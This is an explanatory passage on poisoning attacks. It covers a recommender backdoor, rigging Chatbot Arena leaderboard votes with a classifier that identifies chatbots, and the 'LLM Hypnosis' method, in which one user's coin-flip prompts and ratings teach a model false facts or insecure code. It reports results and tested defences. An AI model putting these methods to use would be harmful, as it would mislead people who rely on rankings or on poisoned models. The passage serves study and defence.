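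Li, Jin and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary recommendation quality as about 5%. On the Amazon data, the hit rate for items that users had actually chosen fell from 0.2013 to 0.1854 after the backdoor training, and to 0.1709 once the fake user was added. The total drop is 3 percentage points, or 15% of the original rate.

### Votes that rank chatbots

People also rate language models, and some of these ratings feed into public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better answer. The site gives each chatbot a rating $r$ and models the probability that $a$ beats $b$ as

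$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

The rating method finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. As in a recommender, one new vote can therefore affect the ratings of chatbots that weren't part of that vote.

An obvious attack is to vote for the target whenever it appears. The chatbots are anonymous during voting, so the attacker first has to recognise the target from its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving a chatbot by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving up four places took 381 votes for the lowest-ranked chatbot considered, but 3,127 for the one in fifth place, which had more votes to outweigh. The attacker also has to go through many comparisons that don't include the target. If the site picks two chatbots at random from 190, the target appears about once in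 95 comparisons, so casting 381 useful votes would take about 36,000 comparisons.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use comparisons that don't include the target chatbot. If the chatbot ranked just above the target appears, the attacker can help the target by voting against that chatbot. More generally, the attacker trains a classifier to identify both chatbots in a comparison and works out which vote would most improve the target's position relative to the chatbot above it.

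They simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 chatbots and cast no rigged votes on the real site. With 20,000 new votes, and assuming the attacker always knew which chatbots were answering, the target rose by about 10 places on average. It rose by 4 places when the attacker voted only when the target appeared. The new method raised the target by 5 or 6 places even when it never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by at most one place. In a more realistic simulation with 25 chatbots, where the attacker had to guess their identities, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

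Several defences helped, but none stopped the attack:

- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. An attacker can avoid this by varying the votes.
- A statistical test for unusual voting caught one version of the new attack. When about 20% of the attacker's votes were ordinary ones, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
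- Discarding votes against a strong favourite still left a gain of 6 or 7 places. This filter also throws away honest votes. If a chatbot really wins 75% of its comparisons with a rival and the threshold is 70%, the filter removes every loss and makes the favourite look unbeatable.

The attack is targeted, but unlike the one-pixel attack, it requires many entries, because each vote is a single entry and the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of them. Limiting the number of votes per day from each internet address would slow the attack, unless the attacker has many addresses.

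### One person's feedback on a language model

Votes on Chatbot Arena change a ranking, but companies also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train language models. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one ordinary user could teach a model something false through these ratings. The user can prompt the model and rate its answers but can't write them.

The attacker therefore asks the model to flip a coin and give a true answer for heads and a false one for tails. The false answer might describe an invented animal called a wag. The attacker gives a thumbs-up to the false answer and a thumbs-down to the true one. The coin flip matters because the attacker can't reward a false answer that the model never gives, and rewarding one that it always gives can't make it more common.

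The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with a method called KTO. Its loss for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[r - z_0]\big), \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The ratio compares the answer's current probability with its probability under a reference model, $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved overall, and $\beta$ is a constant. A thumbs-up thus makes the answer more probable. The attack works if this carries over to ordinary questions that don't mention a coin.

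The attack made false answers more common when the model had to choose between two options. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the share of false choices about invented things rose from 5% to 51%, so the model was about as likely to choose either answer. The share rose to 65% when the attacker added the ordinary question to the coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 80.7%. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion, as 100 of them still produced 73% false choices when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

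The attack was much weaker when the model answered freely. On invented things and financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even when up to 40% of the feedback was poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of answers were false. Insecure code was the exception. After 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs for the tested task switched off a check that protects internet connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

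They also tried DPO, another common training method, and call the results comparable. But the reported effect was only 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones, so the training method seems to matter a great deal.

In this attack, "one" means one person, who gives hundreds of ratings aimed at a particular false statement or habit. Hillel and colleagues simulated that person's feedback and trained the model on it without filtering. They didn't test a defence, so it is unclear how well the attack would work against a company that looks for accounts sending hundreds of similar coin-flip prompts.
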